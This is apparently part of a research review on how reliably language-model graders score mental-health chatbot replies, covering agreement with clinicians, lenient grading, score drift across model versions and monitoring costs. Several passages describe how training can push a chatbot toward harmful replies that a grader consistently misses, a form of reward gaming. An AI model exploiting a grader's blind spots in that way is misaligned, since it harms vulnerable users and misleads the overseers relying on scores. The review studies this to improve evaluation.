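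In a test of a finished chatbot, false alarms partly offset these misses in the total. GPT-4o gave 98 verdicts of high potential for harm, close to the clinicians' 106. In training, however, a false alarm on one response doesn't undo the credit given to a harmful one, and between 151 and 226 of every 1,000 harms like these would go unpenalised. The high repeat-run alphas also suggest that a grader tends to miss the same cases each time. Grading the response again wouldn't catch them, and a model that produced such a harm would reliably get credit for it.

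The figures look even weaker against individual clinicians. Three clinicians rated each conversation, so GPT-4o's 98 harm verdicts can be compared with 294 clinician ratings. In 53 of those comparisons, the clinician had chosen "best practice" or "suboptimal". GPT-4o therefore matched at most 241 of the 322 harm ratings that the clinicians gave, or 75%. The paper counts 61 cases in which GPT-4o underestimated the risk, but it includes only those where GPT-4o chose "best practice" or "suboptimal". In at least 20 more comparisons, GPT-4o must have marked the dimension "not relevant" where a clinician had marked it as potentially harmful.

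False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where harm is rarer than in these test conversations. Those 53 false alarms are 6% of the 868 ratings that clinicians considered best practice or suboptimal. If only one rating in 100 were harmful, a grader with that false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 80% would raise about seven false alarms for every harm it detected.

Of the clinicians' 322 harm ratings, 282 were for omissions, usually failing to ask directly about suicidal thoughts or to point the user to suitable help. The comparison is therefore good evidence that graders can detect a missing question or phone number. Only two ratings were for judgemental or overly validating statements, so it provides very little evidence that graders can detect those.

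GPT-4o did badly on the limits of an AI, the one dimension with a fair number of harmful statements. Clinicians reported high potential for harm in 37 of 270 ratings (14%), mostly because the chatbot had diagnosed the user. GPT-4o did so in 3 of 90 (3%), and only one of those was for a diagnosis. Training a model with this grader would do little to discourage it from diagnosing people, whatever the overall alpha.

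### Why these clinicians agreed

The three Stanford psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues reached alphas of at most 0.21, compared with 0.77 for the VERA-MH raters. The difference is partly due to the rating forms. The psychiatrists rated responses on a five-point scale for qualities such as empathy, while the VERA-MH raters answered narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot had named a crisis service that is open around the clock.

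In early versions, Belli and colleagues gave the grader the whole rubric along with the conversation. It returned a rating for each dimension, but nobody could tell why it gave that rating. The team then broke the rubric into the sequence of questions described earlier, up to 35 in all. They report that this change made clinicians agree more with one another and with the grader. No experiment has separated the effect of the questions' order from the effect of their narrower wording.

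The raters also had more in common than the psychiatrists did. All six worked for Spring Health, and the authors acknowledge that shared procedures and attitudes to risk may have raised the agreement. The team trained the raters beforehand, calculated their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback. An outside panel might agree less if it had only the written rubric, as most developers adopting it would. Every author was employed by Spring Health and held shares in it.

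There is also a statistical reason, which is that the VERA-MH conversations varied widely in quality. Clinicians rated 31% of dimensions best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% potentially harmful, whereas few of the Stanford responses looked dangerous. Raters can agree without narrow items when some answers are much better than others. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to questions from a public counselling forum. Their scales were as broad as the psychiatrists', mostly one to five, yet the alphas were 0.72 to 0.83. Average ratings for overall quality ranged from 2.60 for therapists on the forum to 4.29 for Llama 3.3.

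Belli and colleagues state that VERA-MH scores safety, not effectiveness. Its narrow items can establish that a chatbot asked about suicide and encouraged the user to see someone. They can't establish whether the user felt able to answer truthfully or became more likely to go, and one of the Stanford psychiatrists cared most about whether the user would go. Such judgements are harder to agree on. The Spring Health team contrasts its results with those of MindEval, a test of therapy conversations of 20 to 40 turns, in which clinicians rated quality and helpfulness with substantial inconsistency.

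Because the worst fault decides the rating, two clinicians who differ on one serious item can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. This was the most common disagreement in the study. In 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

### Generous graders

On broad scales, model graders tend to give higher marks than experts do. Li and colleagues had nine models rate forum answers that professionals had also rated. Most gave inflated scores, and they often gave answers written by language models full or nearly full marks for factual accuracy. All nine rated every source as minimally toxic, including answers that professionals had flagged as dismissive or harmful. Most of the models also failed to pick out any of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or factually wrong.

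They also report that the graders ranked the models wrongly, since every grader put Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 on overall quality. This is weak evidence, because the professionals' average scores for the two models were nearly equal, at 3.26 and 3.28.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to measure how much more generously model graders score than human experts. Three experts with psychiatric training and four model graders scored ten responses to each of 1,000 messages on seven qualities, using five-point scales. On average, the model graders scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did, and safety 0.12 to 0.25 points higher.

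A constant bonus of this kind does no harm in GRPO, and neither does a uniformly strict clinician, but the errors that remain after subtracting the bonus can do harm. For GPT-4o's empathy scores, the published averages and squared errors imply a typical remaining error of about 0.85 points per response, which is large when the replies being compared may differ by half a point. Generous grading also does harm when scores reach the top of the scale, because giving every reply a 5 provides no training signal.

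Badawi and colleagues also report ICCs, which ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and informativeness and from 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. They conclude that graders are reliable for practical content and unreliable for safety. But they calculated these ICCs from each model's average over 1,000 conversations, so a high value means that the grader and the experts put the nine models in a similar order. It doesn't show that the grader can choose the better of two replies to the same person, which is what training requires. The safety values may be low partly because the experts scored all nine models within a narrow range, from 4.46 to 4.96.

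Some of the scatter must come from the experts' own ratings. They spent five to ten minutes on each conversation. In that time they read ten responses and gave 70 scores, which works out at four to nine seconds per score.

Asking graders about one fault at a time does not always help. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues had ten professionals write 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a medication or making unsupported assumptions. Five other professionals judged whether each of 1,080 replies contained the fault. Eight model graders did the same, given a definition and an example. Li and colleagues scored the graders by F1, which combines the share of a grader's flags that are right with the share of real faults that it flags. The best grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.50 out of a possible 1.

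About 26% of the replies contained the fault, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 74% of the time, as often as the most accurate grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures also imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught somewhat more than half of the faults and raised more false alarms than it missed faults. The same kind of model can overlook a fault when it rates a reply as a whole and report too many when the instructions name the fault, so leniency is not a fixed trait of graders. Newer models may do better, though GPT-5 scored only 0.49.

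### Agreement on specific criteria

Model graders' ratings match human ratings more closely when a criterion refers to something plainly visible in the text. Reese and colleagues tested seven yes-or-no criteria on 64 chatbot replies to messages that described delusions or hallucinations. Clinicians helped to write the criteria, but the two people who set the reference ratings had no clinical training. Against their consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. Gemini's ratings matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply embellished the delusion, which is harder to define and arguably more dangerous.

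The same team tried a "jury", the majority vote of the three graders, which reached 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone. Two weaker graders can outvote the best one, so a panel helps only if its members are all reasonably good and make different mistakes. For suicide risk, the Spring Health team still recommends pooling several graders, mainly because a grader may favour responses from its own model.

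A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when one answer fits most cases. *SAFE-Teen* tests chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 safety criteria. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 89%. But most of the decisions were that a criterion did not apply. For example, a criterion about romantic role-play is unlikely to apply to a conversation about medication. The alpha for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 0.63, which implies that "does not apply" made up roughly 86% of the answers, so a grader that always gave that answer would have scored nearly as well.

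On the 58 decisions where both the grader and the clinicians' majority judged the chatbot's behaviour, alpha was 0.66. This compares well with the clinicians' 0.55 with one another, though again the majority's judgements are more consistent than those of individual clinicians. The sample is also small, and the team used the same 30 conversations to choose the grader and to revise the rubric.

A lower rate of agreement between grader and clinicians can be a better result if less agreement is expected by chance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) checks chatbots for 809 behaviours that may help or harm a user's psychological, physical or social wellbeing. The majority of expert raters agreed with the grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply chance agreement of 50%, so the grader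 could not have reached 83.3% by giving the same answer every time.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of health assistants that can book appointments and manage prescriptions, uses the most lenient measure of agreement. It reports 79% to 93% "adjacent" agreement between a jury of model graders and licensed clinicians on a scale from 1 to 5. Adjacent agreement normally counts scores one point apart as a match. Two raters scoring at random would match 52% of the time by that standard, and more often if both favoured the top of the scale. The jury agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with one another, but neither figure shows that the jury can distinguish a 4 from a 5.

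HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, has the most specific criteria. According to Vatanparvar and colleagues, only 14% of them can be reused in other conversations. OpenAI compared several graders with physicians and found GPT-4.1 the best. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its F1 as 0.79. F1 depends on how common each answer is, so this score can't be compared directly with the 0.50 in the study by Li and colleagues.

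### The same verdict for different reasons

All of these statistics compare verdicts, but DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons for them. They asked three models whether answers to patients' questions were complete, meaning they left out nothing a patient would need to stay safe. One of their two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about young adults' mental health and pregnancy, with clinicians' notes on what each answer omitted.

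When a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and did not overlap in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn her against weights that could fall on her abdomen. The grader's reason was that it didn't list warning signs and conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that would make lifting unsafe. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, also judged whether the reasons matched, so the percentages are approximate. Two clinicians might also name different omissions, and knowing how often they do would make the 24.6% easier to interpret.

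A grader used to score a test only needs to reach the same verdicts as clinicians, but when it is used for training, its reasons matter too because they determine what the model learns. A model trained on this grader's objections would learn to list warning signs but keep omitting the advice about falling weights, even as its completeness score rose.

The VERA-MH data may show the same thing. Clinicians found high potential for harm in 50% of ratings on guiding users to human help, and GPT-4o found it in a similar share, 56%. But clinicians based 31 of their 134 harm ratings on a failure to address what might stop the user from getting help, and GPT-4o never gave that as its deciding reason. Because the questions stop at the first serious fault, GPT-4o may simply have stopped at a different one.

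DeLucia and colleagues found that the graders' verdicts were poor. They measured the verdicts by AUC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. On MedExpert the AUCs were 0.49 to 0.56. With the same five-point rubric, the medical model OpenBioLLM flagged 5% of the incomplete answers and GPT-5 Mini flagged 93%, but each flagged complete answers about as often, so neither separated good answers from bad ones. Adding worked examples to the instructions made the graders flag more answers but didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenBioLLM reached 89% raw agreement with people on missing content, a result that could make such a grader look trustworthy.

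The study's conclusion that graders and clinicians apply fundamentally different standards goes further than its experiment supports. On MedExpert, the graders had either general instructions or a model-generated checklist, and no clinician had told them what a complete answer to each question should contain. The study therefore shows how graders perform without case-specific criteria written by clinicians, which a rubric is meant to supply.

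On HealthBench, graders that used the physicians' own criteria reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, but the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying those same criteria. As DeLucia and colleagues point out, this comparison is circular, so it can't show how much such criteria would help. Their other HealthBench results also use GPT-4.1's verdicts in place of clinicians', so MedExpert is the better evidence about clinicians.

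### The comparisons side by side

A dash in the last column means that the headline figures don't show whether the grader was too strict or too lenient.

| Study | Task | Reference raters | Statistic | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Five safety ratings for each of 90 simulated conversations | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | Alpha with majority; sensitivity for high potential for harm | 0.77–0.82; 77–85% | GPT-4o balanced overall, lenient on the limits of an AI |
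| Reese and colleagues | Seven yes-or-no criteria on 64 replies about psychosis | 2 raters without clinical training | Kappa with consensus | 0.56–0.75; jury 0.74 | – |
| *SAFE-Teen* | 22 criteria on 30 simulated conversations with teenagers | 10 clinicians, 3 per conversation | Agreement with majority; alpha | 91%; 0.63 (better grader) | – |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Helpful and harmful behaviours in simulated conversations | Majority of experts | Raw agreement; kappa | 83.3%; 0.667 | – |
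| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 for health assistants | Licensed clinicians | Adjacent agreement | 79–93% | – |
| HealthBench, as reported by DeLucia and colleagues | Physicians' criteria for medical conversations | Physicians | F1 | 0.79 | – |
| Li and colleagues, forum answers | Six qualities of 400 answers | 100 professionals, 5 per answer | Average scores | Most graders scored higher than experts | Lenient, especially on accuracy and toxicity |
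| Li and colleagues, provoked faults | One named fault in each of 1,080 replies | 5 professionals | F1 | 0.35–0.50 | More false alarms than misses for the best grader |
| Badawi and colleagues | Seven qualities of 10,000 responses | 3 experts | ICC on model averages | Guidance 0.85–0.95; safety 0.26–0.69 | Lenient, by up to 0.82 points on empathy |
| DeLucia and colleagues | Completeness of 540 answers in MedExpert | Clinicians | AUC | 0.49–0.56 | Too lenient or too strict, depending on the grader |

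### What agreement cannot show

A model grader and a clinician can make the same mistake because they apply the same rubric to the same transcript, and neither knows what the user did after the chat. If the rubric is wrong, higher agreement with clinicians only means that the grader reproduces the rubric's errors more closely.

The psychosis criteria show how this could happen. A reply fails them if it questions the user's delusion or keeps asking about the content or consequences of the user's beliefs. But the same paper cites guidelines under which clinicians encourage patients to re-evaluate such beliefs and consider other explanations. A chatbot might also fail for asking whether voices the user hears are telling them to hurt anyone, which many clinicians would want to know. The criteria may still be right, since what suits a therapist may not suit a chatbot, but a kappa of 0.75 doesn't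 show whether they are.

Agreement also depends on which responses are graded. In the VERA-MH validation, GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.71 when it was Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the team had already noticed in practice sessions that longer, more complicated replies were harder to rate consistently. If changing the chatbot can affect agreement that much, training a chatbot could too, since training deliberately changes its replies.

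Training also shifts a chatbot's responses towards whatever the grader credits. Suppose a grader always passes one kind of harmful reply, which makes up 1% of an ordinary chatbot's output. In a validation study, this would lower raw agreement by at most one percentage point, which nobody would notice. If training then raises the share of such replies to 40%, the grader is wrong on at least 40% of the responses it grades, but the published alpha does not change. To detect this, clinicians would have to rate responses sampled late in training, which none of these comparisons set out to do.

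## Studies of whether a grader's scores stay stable

A validation study describes one grader, one rubric and one set of conversations, but a developer may go on using that grader for months. Its scores can drift, so that a 0.60 stands for better or worse responses than it used to. Drift has four possible causes: random variation between runs, replacement of the grader by another model or version, a change in the conversations, and a revision of the rubric. Each needs a different remedy. Averaging five runs of the grader, for example, reduces only the random variation.

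### Repeated runs of the same grader

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models used as graders had flip rates of 13% to 14% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, which should remove that randomness, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining flips probably occur because the arithmetic on the provider's computers can vary slightly depending on which other requests they are processing.

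Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured this for larger models. Four graders each compared the same pairs of answers to general questions ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on a pair ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%, and nearly all of that came from an eighth of the comparisons, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The totals hardly changed, because errors in both directions cancel over hundreds of questions. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five on all ten runs.

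The VERA-MH graders also gave very similar ratings on repeat runs, probably partly because their criteria are narrow. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less consistency on general chat questions, where the alphas for three models' agreement with their own earlier judgements were only 0.27 to 0.56.

Training uses individual scores, so random errors average out less than they do in a test. If yes-or-no decisions flipped 5% of the time, a second run would change about four of the 80 decisions in a group of eight responses graded on ten criteria each. When the eight responses are equally good, a flip can be the only difference between their scores. GRPO divides that difference by the group's very small standard deviation, so a response that scores higher than seven tied ones gets an advantage of +2.65 however small its lead. Random flips favour different kinds of response on different prompts,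 so they mostly slow training down, whereas a consistent error pushes the model in the same direction every time. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate.

### 880 ways to rate the same interviews

The largest study of what happens when the grader changes is about patients rather than chatbots. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) used 189 recorded interviews in which adults talked to an animated interviewer operated by a person in another room. Each participant had first filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression for a total between 0 and 24. The usual threshold for further assessment is 10, which 30% of participants reached.

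Lin had 11 open models estimate each participant's score from the transcript. The study combined each model with five wordings of the instructions, two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation) and several ways of giving and reading the answers. Each of the resulting 880 graders rated every interview. Lin registered the hypotheses and finalized the analysis code before comparing any rating with the questionnaires.

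The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%. About a fifth came from differences in how graders scored particular participants. Most of the rest came from the wording, the answer format and their combinations with the model.

Lin used AUC to measure how accurately graders distinguished participants who reached the PHQ-8 threshold from those who did not. Of the 880 graders, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70, enough to pass an ordinary accuracy check, but two of those picked at random disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a participant. The clearest example is Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in their typical set-ups. Out of 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom reached the threshold, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and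 miss one.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change when a grader scores everybody higher. A grader's general leniency or severity determined most of the flags. Near the middle of the range, each extra point in a grader's average score led it to flag about 13 more people per 100.

Changing non-clinical details had similar effects. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Running Qwen2.5 7B from a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions, although it was nominally the same model.

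A developer can correct part of this with a small set of participants whose questionnaire scores are known. Lin used 40 such participants to reset each grader's threshold so that it flagged the right share of them. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between graders fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is about which people to flag, and resetting a threshold cannot change the order in which a grader ranks people. Lin also applied corrections from the original data to 86 new interviews, which used an automatic interviewer and automatic transcripts. The uncorrected graders flagged a median of 51% of people, when the true share was 34%. Subtracting each grader's average error on the original data lowered the median to 23%, while thresholds set to match the original share brought it closer to the true share, at 37%.

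The new interviews otherwise gave similar results, with the model accounting for 26.2% of the variance and the participant for 13.0%. It's unclear how far the result extends to the graders that developers use, because the models were small (at most 21 billion parameters) and Lin read off their answer probabilities without letting them reason first. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we don't know whether clinicians would have differed less. Even with a single neutral wording, answer format and transcript version, the model accounted for three times as much variance as the participant, so the main result can't be explained by any of the 880 combinations that nobody would use.

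Scores from two wellbeing graders are therefore not on the same scale, even if both graders have been checked for accuracy. A grader also has to judge the user's state before it can judge the reply. For instance, VERA-MH applies most of its dimensions only if the user has shown some sign of risk, so a grader with a different threshold for "some sign" would rate every later dimension differently.

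### Why rankings can hold while scores move

In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected the 610 HealthBench conversations that three licensed clinicians judged to concern mental health. They collected one response per conversation from each of 20 chatbots, and had three graders (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) apply HealthBench's physician-written criteria to the same stored responses.

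The graders ranked the 20 chatbots almost identically. Any two graders ordered only five to seven of the 190 pairs of chatbots differently, which gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders) of 0.926 to 0.947. But Gemini gave higher scores than the other graders, averaging 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.032 below it and Haiku 0.045 below.

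The average scores that Flathers and colleagues publish imply that the grader accounted for about 28% of the variance, nearly the same as the model's share in Lin's study. The two studies differ in the remaining variance. In the Flathers study, real differences between chatbots made up about 71% of the total, and less than 1% came from graders that favoured different chatbots. A grader's severity doesn't change the ranking as long as it is equally severe with every chatbot.

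Two features of the design helped the graders agree. Each chatbot's score is an average over 610 conversations, so disagreements about single responses average out, whereas Lin's graders had one interview per person. The chatbots' scores also ranged widely, from 0.176 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo raises the grader's share of the variance to about 45%, because the remaining chatbots differ less. The top five were statistically tied, so their order means little under any grader.

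A pass mark depends on absolute scores, so the choice of grader affects how many chatbots pass. With a pass mark of 0.55, seven of the 20 chatbots would pass under GPT-4.1, five under Haiku and 15 under Gemini. A developer who changed graders between two releases could also mistake a difference between graders for an improvement in the chatbot. Kimi K3 scores lower than the older Kimi K2.6 under all three graders, but its 0.652 under Gemini is higher than K2.6's 0.600 under GPT-4.1.

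A grader's general severity matters less in training, because it cancels out when GRPO compares each reply's score with the group average. The gaps between scores still matter, as well as their order. If one grader gives three replies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the order is the same. But the averages are 0.43 and 0.37, so training reinforces the middle reply under the first grader and discourages it under the second. Like the model averages in the study by Badawi and colleagues, a tau near 0.95 for whole chatbots gives little information about how graders would order eight replies to one message.

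### New versions of the same model

Developers often have to replace a grader because providers withdraw old models. During the study reported in *LLM Judges as Raters*, one model version became unavailable partway through. The paper's other results suggest that upgrading within the same model family amounts to changing the grader, since one such upgrade shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

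Ayyagari compared two adjacent versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, as graders of ten chatbots. The two versions ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite orders (a tau of 0.78, compared with an average of 0.90 to 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version). On a separate test scored out of 10, the average mark fell from 8.33 to 7.64. A drop of that size could easily have hidden an improvement in the chatbots.

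*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the most worrying case for training. After a move from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the grader gave 93% of a fixed set of proposals the same score. The move replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, not far from the 70% that random selection would replace. The grader had largely stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones, which greater strictness, the usual explanation for such shifts, would not by itself cause. If each response in a training group of eight had a 93% chance of receiving the same score, 56% of groups would have eight identical scores, and the model would learn nothing from them.

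A newer version of a model may not be a better grader. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax on four datasets and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next.

### New kinds of conversation

An unchanged grader can become less accurate when the chatbots it grades change. The VERA-MH validation may show this. GPT-4o's alpha as a grader fell from 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 on conversations with the much newer Gemini 3. The samples of 30 are small, but the 95% intervals (0.87 to 0.96 and 0.59 to 0.81) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

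GPT-4o was grading its own conversations in the first case, which might have helped it, but *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports similar results with the other three graders. The clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations. This suggests that Gemini 3's replies were harder for both clinicians and models to rate. But three chatbots are too few to show that newer ones are harder to grade in general, and alpha also depends on how much the ratings vary within each set of 30.

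Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect better in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, an experiment with mathematics problems. They trained graders to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older, weaker models. Every grader was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Graders trained on the newer answers did better on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the loss came from unfamiliarity and not from the newer answers being harder to grade. Most wellbeing graders follow written instructions and have had no such training, so their accuracy may decline more slowly as new models appear.

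### Criteria that change as people read

The fourth source of drift is the rubric. Deliberate revisions are the easiest to handle because the developer knows when they happened. For example, the published VERA-MH validation applies to an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenAI also warns that its measures change over time. A rubric can also become less useful during training as the model learns to satisfy it.

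People also change their standards without rewriting anything. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model whose task was to list well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria once they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns.

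The scores would have risen after that change even if the model had not improved. A clinician's scores could also shift over a hundred replies that all end in the same stock sentence about a crisis line. The clinician might at first want the sentence to fit the person's situation and later accept it as normal, or might grow tired of it and mark it down.

According to Shankar and colleagues, this happens because people work out their criteria by grading, not because they are careless. Since people also need criteria in order to grade, the criteria may never fully settle. The study covered only nine developers in short sessions, so it can't show how often clinicians do this. If this is common among clinicians, the plan to have them write a rubric once is too optimistic, and they should at least read a good number of responses before they finish it.

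Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In Lin's study, telling the grader to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported lowered the share flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced policy change by keeping the same model and adding an instruction to be strict and choose the lower score when in doubt. A developer who edits a grader's instructions should treat the result as a new grader, even if the edit is an improvement. When Sterna and colleagues split a confusing flag into two clearer ones, agreement improved greatly, but the old and new counts no longer measured the same thing.

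### What a monitoring scheme can detect

The obvious safeguard is to have clinicians label a fresh sample of responses every few months and compare their labels with the grader's. Suppose they label 200 each time, and agreement falls from 80% to 74%. Chance alone makes the difference between two such samples vary, with a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 200) = 0.042

The 0.06 fall in agreement is about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. If agreement really had fallen by that much, a test with 200 responses per sample would detect it only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 770 responses per sample.

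With three clinicians each spending five minutes per response, that is over 190 hours of work every time. Pooling four quarterly samples on each side of the change would provide enough responses, but the developer would find out a year late. The calculation also assumes 200 separate conversations. Applying ten criteria to each of 20 conversations would also give 200 decisions, but they would provide much less information, because a grader that misreads a conversation tends to get several criteria wrong.

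Overall agreement can also stay at 80% while the grader misses more harmful responses, which is the most serious kind of error. Its errors might be split evenly between false alarms and missed harms at first, and later all be missed harms. To notice this, the developer has to track missed harms separately, which is difficult because few responses in an ordinary sample are harmful. If 5% are, a sample of 200 contains ten, and a grader that caught eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. To estimate the rate more precisely, clinicians would have to label extra conversations chosen because they are likely to contain harm.

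Re-grading the same items is far more efficient when the grader itself may have changed. The developer keeps a set of responses that clinicians have already labelled and runs each new grader on them. Suppose the old grader was right on 160 of 200 responses and the new one is right on 148, having lost 16 correct verdicts and gained 4. The 180 items on which nothing changed add no noise, so the net loss of 12 is about 2.7 standard errors. This method would detect a true change of that kind about three times in four, with no new clinician time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-grading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes that shifted scores.

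A fixed set of conversations labelled by clinicians can only reveal changes in how the grader scores old material. The grader could match every label in the set and still misjudge a style of reply that didn't exist when the set was labelled. The set also can't show whether the clinicians would still give the same labels, so some of the old conversations should go back to them with the earlier labels hidden.

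| Check | Change it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same grader twice on the same items | Random variation between runs | Errors the grader makes every time |
| Run a new grader on old labelled items | Replacement of the grader, or new instructions | Problems with new kinds of conversation |
| Have clinicians label fresh conversations | Any fall in agreement | Small falls; the cause of a fall |
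| Have clinicians re-label old items | A change in the clinicians' standards | Changes in the grader |

Together, the checks can narrow down why agreement has fallen. If the grader and clinicians agree less on new conversations but the grader's verdicts on the old items stay the same, the grader hasn't changed, so either the conversations or the clinicians have. If the clinicians also label the old items as they did before, the cause is probably the conversations. The developer then needs new examples or clearer criteria for them, and a different grader might not help.

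## Studies of how much clinician time a rubric saves

Writing the rubric and regularly checking the grader use up some of the clinician time that the grader is meant to save. The saving comes from applying the criteria. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, found that a model graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds for about 5 cents, while clinicians took about ten minutes. The total saving therefore depends on how many responses a rubric can cover before someone has to write another.

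### Specific and general criteria

If a user mentions a drawer full of saved-up pills, a clinician writing a rubric for that conversation could include "suggests giving the pills to someone else tonight", which is easy to check but useless for nearly every other conversation. A general rubric might ask only for "a safe response to suicidal thoughts", which covers many more conversations but leaves the grader to decide what is safe, a judgment the clinicians were supposed to supply.

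*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) places HealthBench among the rubric sets that take the most clinician time to write. HealthBench contains more than 48,000 criteria, developed with 262 physicians. Specific criteria do seem to improve grading. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that graders told good answers from bad ones better with human-written rubrics for individual questions than with coarser rubrics. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of personal health assistants, a grader's agreement with six experts rose from an ICC of 0.291 to 0.876 when more specific, reusable criteria replaced general principles.

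### A new rubric for every case

One way to keep the precision is to have clinicians write a rubric for each case and reuse it on every new version of the software. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, where 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases. The software, made by Canvas Medical, turns recordings of medical visits into chart notes, so the rubrics applied to those notes and not to chatbot conversations.

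For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria, typically five. A second clinician did the same independently. The team accepted a rubric only if, over three runs, the model grader's lowest score for the best note was above its highest score for the worst. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics created for the study passed. This selection partly explains the large gap between the best and worst notes under the accepted rubrics (a median of 83 points out of 100).

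OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric per case from the same material, at about 2 cents each. Clinicians spent 17.7 minutes on each of their rubrics, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour. To compare the two sets of rubrics, Shah and colleagues had the grader rank ten notes per case under each rubric and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed.

| Software versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and the model's |
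|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

On the later notes, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. That is a modest standard, since a tau of 0.44 means that two rubrics put about 72% of pairs of notes in the same order (ignoring ties). Much of the convergence also came about because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other on the later notes, which were better and more alike, and so harder to rank.

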